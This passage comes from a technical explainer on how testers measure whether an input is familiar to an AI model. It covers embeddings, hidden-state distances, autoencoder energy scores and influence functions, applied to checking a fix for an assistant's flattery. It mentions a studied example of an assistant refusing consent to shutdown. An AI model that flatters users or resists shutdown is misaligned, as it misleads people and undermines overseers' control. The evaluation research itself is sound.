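The next experiment tested whether the duplicates change what a model can do. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on the training texts closest to the benchmark that were not duplicates. These are the accuracies on the half whose duplicates the model had not trained on:

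| Fine-tuned on | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 66.0% | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| Exact duplicates of the other half | 87.3% | 48.8% | 43.4% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 53.6% | 28.4–36.8% |
| Nearest texts that were not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

The control texts, though close in embedding space, brought no real gain on any benchmark and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. This suggests that such closeness is not enough to teach a skill.

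Of the three benchmarks, MuSR shows the clearest contrast, but its nearest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so the result is better evidence about moderately distant texts than about close ones. On MBPP, the semantic duplicates beat the control by 4.8 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference could be chance. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates did not help. The three results fit the view that similarity alone does not make a training text helpful, but none of them identifies a very close text that does not help.

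Semantic duplicates can also raise accuracy at more realistic rates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. To match this rate for MuSR, they mixed 500 synthetic duplicates, four for each of 125 items, into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes over the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates, for Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

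Gains on MuSR and ZebraLogic did not carry over to related benchmarks, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. The related benchmark for MuSR may have been too hard to show a gain, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. However, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on a related coding benchmark from 55% to 67%.

Embedding distance is therefore a good way to find candidates, but someone still has to read them. In the flattery example, the search might return a transcript in which an agent merges a finished export feature whose tests actually pass. Its wording and subject are very close to those of test R, but it wouldn't teach a model to check a false claim. The judge can ask whether learning the training example would be enough to pass the test.

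### Choices that change the neighbours

The list of nearest neighbours depends heavily on the embedding model. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten models on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific papers. The models arranged whole disciplines in similar ways, but within a discipline and period, two models shared on average only eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper. If a prompt's neighbours are all about essays, they may therefore still be about essays under another model, but the nearest training example will often be different.

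Some of the ten models were not built for comparing documents, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026) looked separately at contrastive models, which learn by pulling related texts together and pushing others apart. It measured agreement as the number of neighbours two models share, divided by the number on either list. Pairs of contrastive models scored 0.7–0.8 for the single nearest neighbour and about 0.4 for the nearest fifty. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024), which compared the passages that different models retrieve for queries, found the least agreement on short lists, so a tester can't assume that models will agree most on the top match.

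The number of neighbours also matters for a single model. With *k* = 1, one stray text in the reference sample is enough to make an input look familiar, while a large *k* can make an input look new even if the sample contains several texts like it. For example, if the developer's post-training mix holds 20 transcripts of agents declining to merge faulty code, test R will be close to that mix at *k* = 1 or *k* = 10 and much further away at *k* = 50. Reporting the distance at several values of *k* would show this.

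Cosine values from different models are not comparable. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the similarity of random pairs of Reddit comments with three models. The average was 0.924 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with MPNet. *TATA* (2023) treats 0.70 as the threshold for two passages being on the same topic. That may suit the version of MPNet it uses, but nearly every pair of texts would pass with DeBERTa. The tester should report the average for random pairs next to the result.

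Text length also affects similarity scores. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and compared them with each other. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no meaningful correlation between text length and the components of its model's embeddings. The effect evidently depends on the model, and truncating some texts is an easy way to check for it.

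The tester also has to decide how long the chunks should be. Spiesberger and colleagues kept only chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens, which suits programming problems. The prompt in the invented fix item has 11 words, so on its own it would fall below the minimum. Test R has the opposite problem, because its input includes a repository as well as the developer's message. If the tester embeds everything together, the embedding may reflect the code much more than the request. Some models also drop any text beyond their length limit. Treny Ortega notes that one popular model, MiniLM, processes at most 256 tokens by default and so truncated almost half of the papers. If the failed tests appear at the end of a long log, a model like this would leave them out of the embedding.

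An embedding search can miss a match when the two texts differ in format or language. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the pretraining data for MBPP's questions and solutions separately, but joined them when searching the post-training data, where each prompt comes with its response. For the assistant, a long instruction that appears in every input would make all the inputs look similar, so the tester should measure distance both with and without it. About 8% of the MBPP duplicates were in another programming language and 1% were in another human language. An embedding model trained only on English would probably have missed some of these.

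### Topic or stance

The rankings of P, Q and R also depend on what the embedding model treats as similar. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) illustrates this using the sentence "Mary gave the book to John". A model that only counts words treats "John gave the book to Mary" as identical to the original. Another model may place "John gave the book to Mary" further from the original than "Mary gave the dictionary to John".

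Many embedding models respond mainly to topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high cosine similarity despite their opposite meanings. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) found that arguments for and against a proposal often have high text similarity because they discuss the same things.

Stance, the position a writer takes, matters in the flattery example. In the fix item, the user claims that the work is finished and wants approval. The users in P and R do the same, while the user in Q doubts the work. The following similarities to the fix item are invented, but they show how two reasonable models could disagree:

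| Test | Model sensitive to topic | Model sensitive to stance |
|---|---|---|
| P, the paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Q, with "not" added | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| R, the coding task | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The topic model ranks Q nearest to the fix item and R farthest, as the count of shared trigrams did. The stance model puts R close to the fix item and Q far from it. Both models capture real similarities between the texts. The stance model is the better guide to where the fix should apply if the assistant flatters people whenever they sound confident, while the topic model is better if the assistant learned to be honest only about essays.

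A tester can find out which kind of model they have by comparing pairs of texts whose relation is known. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses three sentences, the first of which should be much closer to the second than to the third, and reports that most general-purpose models fail this simple test. For the flattery fix, the tester could write fifty requests for approval and give each one three companions: a paraphrase, a version in which the user doubts the work, and a confident request about a different kind of work. A model that captures meaning at all should place the paraphrase nearest the original. The model gives topic more weight than stance if it places the doubtful version next, and the reverse if it places the confident request next. The companions should be similar in length so that length doesn't affect the order.

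If no available model passes, the tester can train one. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* fine-tuned MPNet on sets of three sentences written by a language model, which made it better at separating a statement from its negation. *TATA* builds two embeddings, one that depends on topic and one that does not. Reporting the distance in each embedding, rather than a single distance, would show that R is new in topic but familiar in stance.

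## Reading distance from the model's own activations

Texts that are similar according to an embedding model may not be similar for the assistant under test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* that the embeddings of "2+3+4=?" and "8-0+9=?" had a cosine similarity of only 0.65, though the two sums require much the same skill. The first sum was closer to a product of powers of *x* and *y* (0.83) and to a long calculation with three-digit multiplications (0.78). Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how many tokens the expressions share. When they used embeddings to tell apart five areas of mathematics, such as algebra and geometry, the results were close to guessing for nearly half of the pairs.

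How the assistant responds to a prompt depends on its activations. If two prompts produce nearly the same activations, the assistant will likely respond to them similarly, even if a separate embedding model places them far apart.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. A tester who has the model's weights can run the reference sample and the test input through the model, record the hidden states at a chosen layer, and compute the same distances as for embeddings. The tester still needs a reference sample, because this method differs from the embedding method only in which vectors it compares.

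### Distance between hidden states

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tried this on the first LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the vector of its last token. In models of this kind a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole input. These are the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, without any fine-tuning:

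| Familiar data | Outside data | 7B model | 65B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Unrelated datasets | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Newsgroup posts | Unrelated datasets | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Half the types of banking request | The other half | 0.896 | 0.951 |
| Half the types of travel request | The other half | 0.895 | 0.959 |

Cosine distance did about as well. A score based on how confidently the model assigned a text to one of the familiar categories did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.94 on the unrelated datasets.

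As with the likelihood ratio, differences in length and format may explain the near-perfect scores on unrelated datasets. The larger model did clearly better on the banking and travel requests. LLaMA's pretraining data probably included plenty of text about banking and travel, so these scores measure distance from a small set of task examples, not from its full pretraining data.

A developer could do the same with the flattery fix by recording the state at the last token of every fix prompt and of P, Q and R. States recorded before the fix would show which prompts the assistant already represented alike. States recorded after it would also reflect the training's changes, and comparing the two sets could show whether R's state had moved along with those of the essay prompts.

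### The path through the layers

The distance at a single layer can miss differences that appear earlier in the processing. Wang and colleagues argue that this is common in mathematics, because answers are short strings of digits and very different problems can end in the same one. The sum 1 + 3 and the integral of *x* from 1 to 3 both come to 4. They therefore follow a text's distance from the reference through all the layers. If *m*ₗ is the squared Mahalanobis distance at layer *l*, their score is

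*S* = (1/*L*) Σ |*m*ₗ − *m*ₗ₋₁|, summed over the *L* layers.

Suppose one problem has squared distances of 4, 6, 5 and 5 at successive layers, and another has 4, 12, 3 and 5. Both end at 5, so the last layer alone cannot distinguish them, but the average change between layers is 1 for the first problem and 6.3 for the second.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 360 arithmetic word problems. They then mixed new problems from the same collection with problems from other sources, and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer. The score's AUROC was 0.988 when the outside problems were harder ones in areas such as geometry and number theory, and 0.926 when they came from other collections of fairly simple word problems. The best results from older methods were 0.856 and 0.603, respectively.

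The graphs of the hidden states suggest why. For all problems, the states changed little in the first 20 of the 32 layers. After that they changed more, but they settled within a few layers for familiar problems and kept changing for outside problems. Wang and colleagues call this settling "early stabilization", and take it to mean that the model has largely finished its reasoning on a familiar problem before the last layers.

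If that is right, the score should also indicate which problems the model gets wrong, but its correlation with whether the answer was correct was only about 0.15. This was still higher than for the older methods. The score was, however, very good at identifying which collection a problem came from.

Another score based on the layers needs no reference sample at all. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, ask how much the next layer's numbers would change if those of the current layer changed very slightly. For hidden state *h*ₗ and the function *f* that computes the next layer from it, they calculate

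φₗ = Σ (∂*f*ᵢ / ∂*h*ⱼ)², summed over every output *i* and every input *j*.

A large value indicates a sharp step between the layers, meaning that small differences in the input become large differences in the output. Computing every term would be slow, so they estimate the sum from 50 pairs of random vectors. They hypothesize that training smooths these steps for the kind of data the model trains on and leaves them mostly unchanged for other data.

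They tested it on two older models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, after fine-tuning each to classify texts. The score did better than other methods that need only the weights, by a wider margin on complex datasets. This makes it attractive to an outsider who has a model's weights but not its training data, but the tester cannot choose the reference data. The smoothness presumably reflects all of the model's training, which for a modern assistant includes several stages.

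### Counting surprising features

*At the Edge of Understanding* measures novelty with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many. People can often interpret the features, for instance as a topic or a grammatical role, though the method does not depend on this. For a hidden state *x*, the autoencoder computes the strength of each feature, *z*, and then rebuilds the state from the features:

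*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), rebuilt state = *Dz*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets most features stay inactive. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimise

|*x* − *Dz*|² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. A hidden state unlike those in the autoencoder's training data may be hard to rebuild, or may need an unusual collection of features. The study combines both signs in an energy score:

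*F*(*x*) = |*x* − *Dz*|² / *s* + Σ *z*ᵢ log[(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ].

Here *s* is the median rebuilding error on the autoencoder's training data, so the first term is 1 for a token with typical error and 3 for one with three times that error. In the second term, *p*ᵢ is the fraction of training tokens on which feature *i* is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on one token in ten has a weight of 2.2, and one active on one token in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. A feature active on half the tokens has a weight of zero, and one active more often has a negative weight, which lowers the score. The score multiplies each weight by the feature's strength.

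For example, a token might have the typical rebuilding error, which adds 1, and two active features. One feature is active on a tenth of tokens and has strength 2, so it adds 4.4. The other is active on one token in a thousand and has strength 0.5, so it adds 3.5. The total is 8.9.

### Typos in a model that has never seen one

The model trained only on the typo-free TinyStories corpus had 25 million parameters. It read text one character at a time, so that a misspelling could not change how a tokenizer divided the word. The researchers also trained autoencoders on the model's hidden states for the same stories. They made each typo by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation.

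The number of different features active over a story rose almost linearly with the percentage of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the model's sixth layer than for the clean text. This is an average over 50 stories with 50 random placements of the typos, and it varied very little between placements.

The researchers also scored two other kinds of text, so the energy score puts changes of spelling and style on one scale:

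| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Stories without typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

By this measure, a familiar story with half its words misspelled is further from the training data than a modern poem. The formula's first term is about 1 for a typical familiar token, so scores above 500 must come almost entirely from the features, unless the code scales the reconstruction error differently from the published formula.

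The energy score separated clean stories from those with 20% of words misspelled with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With 80% of words misspelled, the figures were 0.999, 0.982 and 0.784. Correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 at 20%, but the energy score and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.66 at 80%. Different scores are therefore likely to agree on wildly unusual inputs but disagree on borderline ones, where testers most need a measurement.

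The energy score also partly indicated what the model had yet to learn. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the small model on stories with typos, chosen by energy score. Training on stories above the 70th percentile led to a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom tenth. Stories chosen by Mahalanobis distance or entropy helped less. The gain was minimal when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because Llama's pretraining data already included many typos.

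### Typos and wrong answers

The same study tested whether typos make larger models less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The researchers misspelled words in the questions but left numerals alone, since changing a number could make a question impossible to answer. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano writes out its reasoning before answering, and most of its reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

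As the number of typos increased, Llama's accuracy fell and its number of active features rose. But both figures are averages at each level of typos, so they do not show that the questions with the most extra features were the ones Llama got wrong. Anything that increases steadily with the number of typos, including the number of typos itself, would show the same pattern.

Llama's accuracy fell less when the researchers repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of the benchmark designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training. Typos in 75% of words reduced its accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, less than half the fall that typos in 5% of words caused on the original MMLU. One possible reason is that Llama had memorised some MMLU questions and the typos interfered with its recall. If so, the original result partly measures how fragile memorised answers are, and MMLU-CF better shows how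 typos affect understanding.

### The autoencoder's own training data

An energy score depends on two sets of training data, the model's and the autoencoder's. In the TinyStories experiment they were the same. For Llama, the researchers used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had already trained on hidden states from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama's own pretraining data covered far more than chat. A passage could therefore get a high score because text like it is rare in chatbot conversations, even though Llama was trained on thousands of similar passages.

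Research on image models faces the same difficulty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) avoids it by training the autoencoders on the image classifier's full training set, which is rarely possible for a language model. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) points out that a fixed autoencoder may receive hidden states unlike any it was trained on, and uses a high reconstruction error as a warning not to rely on the autoencoder. The energy score instead treats this error as evidence about the model.

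The choice of autoencoder also affects how many features activate. The typo study needed a kind in which this number can vary, because another common kind always activates the same number. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) argues for a fixed number when detecting unusual images, because without it a new input can weakly activate many features and blur the signal. This effect may partly explain the extra features that typos activated. More generally, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that training an autoencoder to reconstruct familiar states does not guarantee how its features behave on unfamiliar ones.

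As a control, before calling test R new to the assistant, the developer could compute the energy score for coding transcripts from the assistant's own post-training data. If those transcripts also score far above ordinary chat, the autoencoder is reacting to code in general. If R scores well above them, its high score is more likely due to the assistant than to the autoencoder's reaction to code.

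Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that seems at first to contradict the typo study. They found that harder inputs produce sparser hidden states, meaning that fewer numbers carry most of the activation. One of their measures is the share of the final hidden state's sum of squares that comes from the largest tenth of its numbers. On 500 mathematics problems in five grades of difficulty, sparsity rose with each grade. In a small model trained from scratch, hidden states for familiar inputs gradually became denser, while those for unfamiliar inputs stayed comparatively sparse.

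These findings can both be true. Jin and colleagues measured raw activations in the last layer, where they found the effect to be strongest, while the typo study counted an autoencoder's features in earlier layers. A rule such as "new inputs activate more" may therefore hold for one measurement and not the other. Jin and colleagues also found the trend clear only across whole datasets and noisy for single inputs, which limits its use for judging one honeypot. Longer inputs also had sparser states. They interpret length as a form of difficulty, but a tester cannot tell from a sparse state whether the prompt is unfamiliar or merely long.

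### Length, and scores that rank backwards

Text length can account for nearly all of a detector's apparent success. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several activation-based scores on language models of up to 4 billion parameters. The reference set contained ordinary texts, and the outside texts were the kind a moderator might want to catch, such as spam. These outside texts differed from the reference set but were not necessarily new to the models.

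One score, which combines how widely the token vectors are spread with how far they drift between layers, detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir drew equal numbers of ordinary and spam messages from each range of text lengths, the AUROC fell to 0.530. A different score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, so length does not explain every good result. Matching discards texts whose lengths occur in only one group, and for one score it left only 30% of the spam data. The matched results therefore describe a different population from the raw ones, but they test more fairly whether a score detects anything besides length.

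In the flattery example, the repository would probably give R a high distance on many of these scores, even if the assistant treated the developer's claim exactly as it treats a claim about an essay. The developer could check this by attaching a similar repository to an ordinary essay request and measuring how much the distance changes.

Saghir's main score summarises each text with nine numbers that describe how its activations change from layer to layer, then measures its Mahalanobis distance from the reference. On a length-matched set of tweets containing hate speech, the AUROC was 0.444, meaning that the hateful tweets tended to be scored as closer to the reference than new ordinary tweets. Yet a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the same nine numbers reached 0.644, so they did contain information about the difference.

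The explanation lies in how spread out the groups are. For any group of texts,

mean squared distance from the reference = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread around that centre.

Suppose there is only one coordinate, and ordinary tweets are centred on the reference with a standard deviation of 3. Their mean squared distance from the reference is 0 + 9 = 9. If hateful tweets are centred one unit away with a standard deviation of 2, their mean squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the AUROC would be about 0.41, even though the hateful tweets are centred farther from the reference.

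The hateful tweets in the real data followed this pattern, with a more distant centre and a tighter spread. When Saghir equalised the spread of the two groups, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The same adjustment made the score worse for spam, which had a larger spread than ordinary messages, so it does not work in general. Rankings were also reversed for ironic tweets (0.435) and, barely, for toxic comments on news sites (0.467). Reversals were not typical, however. In ten further comparisons, five scores were clearly better than chance and the other five were inconclusive.

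One independent researcher ran the study on small models, but the arithmetic applies to any distance from a centre. The problem is a particular risk for a suite of honeypots written from one template, because such prompts are likely to form a tight group. A tester can guard against it by first scoring some clearly novel inputs and checking that they come out as distant.

### The "wrong questions" argument

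In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach of using a model trained only on in-distribution data to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their argument mainly concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories.

Training rewards a classifier only for learning the differences that separate its categories, so an input from outside the training data may produce the same internal features as a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. When two inputs have the same features, no other distance computed from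 those features can separate them.

Even when an outside input's features differ from those of the training data, only a few of the hundreds or more directions in a hidden state may distinguish it. A distance that gives weight to every direction adds noise that obscures the useful ones. Li and colleagues used the outside data to select the most useful directions, which improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one outside dataset made detection worse on others, and in practice a tester does not know in advance what the outside data will be.

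Some methods use the classifier's uncertainty instead of its features. Li and colleagues object that being unsure which category an input belongs to is different from being unsure whether it belongs to any. A photograph that shows several objects makes a classifier uncertain even if it comes from the training distribution. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their categories, as about familiar images.

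Li and colleagues conclude that these methods measure whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, rather than whether it comes from a different distribution. They tried combining the two kinds of score, adding examples of outside data and using larger models. Some of these changes improved results on some datasets, but none removed this mismatch.

### When the overlap is the answer

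This argument seems right about whether an input came from the training distribution. But a tester checking a behavioural fix usually wants to know whether the model will treat the input as a familiar case, so it is useful to learn that the network does not register dogs as new. Its features for dogs resemble its features for cats, so it will probably label many of the dogs as cats. A detector that correctly flagged the dogs as outside the training set would not have shown this.

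The overlap could even be good news for the fix. If the assistant's activations for P are indistinguishable from those for the fix item, the training has a good chance of affecting its response to P. Li and colleagues accept part of this point. They distinguish detecting a shift from coping with it, and note that designers deliberately build networks whose predictions stay the same under harmless changes. A paraphrase is one such change.

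The reply answers the objection about overlapping features, but the problem of irrelevant directions remains. The distance between R and the fix data may come mostly from directions that represent programming, while the assistant's choice between honesty and flattery depends on a few others. R would then look far away although the fix applies to it. Conversely, Q could look close although the fix does not apply to it, if its activations differ from the fix item's only in the direction that represents the user's doubt and that small difference determines the response.

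Similar activations are also weaker evidence of similar behaviour in an assistant than in a classifier. A classifier's last features completely determine its label, whereas an assistant writes its response token by token, with each token depending on all the text so far. In test R, it may also read a log file halfway through. Two prompts can therefore start with nearly the same activations and lead to different actions. An assistant can also treat an input as familiar and still respond incorrectly. For example, if it learned to find fault with every confident claim, it would treat a developer's true claim that an export feature works as another familiar case and wrongly find fault with it.

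### From image classifiers to language models

The objection about overlapping features is weaker for language models. A network with three categories can ignore the difference between cats and dogs, but a language model that ignored it would make mistakes when predicting the next word of text about animals. Pretraining rewards a vast number of such distinctions, and the results of Liu and colleagues on banking and travel requests suggest that many of them survive in the hidden states. Larger models and varied data also reduced the overlap for images, but slowly. On the hardest comparison, even the largest image model that Li and colleagues examined, pretrained on internet-scale data, had an error of more than 5% that no method using its features could remove.

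Li and colleagues included one language model, BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar examples, each uncertainty score also accepted more than 90% of the examples from two outside datasets. But one of those datasets, SNLI, has the same task and the same three answers. A model that had learned the task well should treat SNLI examples as familiar, so the SNLI result is poor evidence of a defect.

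Fine-tuning could make a language model more like the classifiers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse the longer a model trained to classify the familiar data. Their own results suggest that training the model to generate the answer as text largely avoids this. Assistants are trained this way, which is mildly reassuring, but fine-tuning a model to fix a narrow problem might still erase some distinctions between inputs.

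The objection about irrelevant directions applies here almost unchanged. Saghir's results show the problem in language models, where a classifier built on nine numbers was useful but a distance computed from the same numbers was misleading. This suggests measuring only along directions connected with the behaviour. A developer could collect the assistant's activations before honest and flattering replies, train a simple classifier to separate them, and check which side R falls on. The relevant direction might track something broader than praise, such as the persona the assistant adopts. It is also uncertain whether a direction learned from essays would work on code. When Saghir applied a classifier trained on two sources of toxic text to a third, its AUROC was 0.555, with a margin of error that included chance.

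## Tracing which training examples influence the response

The measures so far compare a test input with training texts, directly or through the model's activations, but they do not estimate whether a training example affected the response. A training example close to the test input does not necessarily affect the response, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with near neighbours that were not duplicates.

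We can instead define a training example as close to a test input if the model would respond differently to that input had it never trained on the example. The direct way to check this is leave-one-out retraining: remove the example, train the model again and compare the responses. This takes a full training run for every example, so it is infeasible for all the training data of a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning from robust statistics.

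### The formula

Let *θ* be the model's parameters, L(*z*, *θ*) its loss on a training example *z*, and *f*(*θ*) a number that describes the response, usually the log probability of a particular reply to the test prompt. The influence of *z* on *f* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, *θ*).

The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss on *z* would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training on *z* pushes the parameters the opposite way, so the formula has a minus sign. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse converts the push into a parameter change, which is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and larger where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by the gradient ∇*f* then gives the change in the response. With *N* training examples, removing *z* changes *f* by about −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

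Suppose a model has one parameter, which sets the probability *p* that it reviews work honestly instead of flattering the user: *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). It trains on eight honest examples and two flattering ones, so its loss is lowest at *p* = 0.8. At that point the gradient of the loss is −0.2 for an honest example and 0.8 for a flattering one, and the Hessian is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16. If *f* is log *p*, its gradient is 0.2. The influences are therefore

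- honest example: −0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.25
- flattering example: −0.2 × (1/0.16) × 0.8 = −1.

This model is simple enough to retrain exactly:

| Examples removed | Predicted change in log *p* | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One honest | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| One flattering | +0.100 | +0.105 |
| Six honest | −0.150 | −0.470 |

The estimates are good for single examples but much too small for the group of six, because the formula is a linear approximation around the trained parameters. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) describes this as a general weakness of the formula for groups, since removing many examples can change the parameters a lot.

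### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two small matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part has a trillion entries, while the two matrices have 2 million in total. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along the approximation's main directions.

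Grosse and colleagues also held fixed the attention parameters, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. More fundamentally, developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and large networks may have many equally good minima, so the formula no longer matches leave-one-out retraining. With some adjustments, it estimates how the response would change if the model learned a little more from *z* while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local change, not against full retraining. They expect the method to miss larger effects, such as when an example helps the model reorganise its internal representations.

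Gradient similarity takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) gives TracIn and LESS as examples. Leaving out the Hessian would not change the ranking in the one-parameter model, where the Hessian scales every score equally, but it can change the ranking when there are more parameters. Suppose two training examples have equally large gradients in different directions, and both directions matter equally to the response, but the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in the other. Gradient similarity gives the two examples the same score, although the one in the flatter direction has 100 times the influence.

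Even with these shortcuts, researchers have to compute a gradient for every candidate text. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so they search a sample.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They selected candidate training sequences in two ways. The first kept the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which takes little compute but misses any influence from texts on the same theme in different words. The second scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, handling dozens of queries at once to reduce the compute per query.

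In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. Counting shared phrases would have missed the two most influential sequences for the largest model. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a computer asks why its crew must leave, and the second described a man dying of thirst in a desert.

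The science fiction fits Kutasov and colleagues' hypothesis that models sometimes fall back on pretraining. But a larger, fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, and Grosse and colleagues traced it through smaller pretrained models, so the result does not explain why the assistant gave that reply. Their examples also usually leave out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. This may make the rankings look more meaningful than they are.

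More surprisingly, influence also depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured the influence of different ways of stating it. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came last. With the name first, the influence fell sharply, and what remained evidently came from the name alone, since deleting the rest of the sentence did not change it. Similarly, swapping the order of English sentences and their Mandarin translations in a passage cut its influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation from 0.116 to 0.030.

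"Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" shares six of its nine trigrams with the original sentence and means the same, so it would probably be close to the original by both phrase counts and embeddings, but it is far away by influence. Grosse and colleagues caution that full training might still generalise across word order in ways that a local estimate cannot detect.

### Facts and procedures

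*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) used the same method to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. For two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the study ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 questions of each kind.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The influential documents often demonstrated the procedure instead. For 20 questions about the slope of a line, code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced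 one slope question also tended to influence the others, which was not generally true of factual questions.

By this measure, a slope question with new numbers can be close to a JavaScript function that shares hardly any words with it. The sample might have missed rare documents containing the answers, but Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because low-ranked documents contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps. They did not examine the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning may have contributed something that the rankings omit.

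### Influence within post-training data

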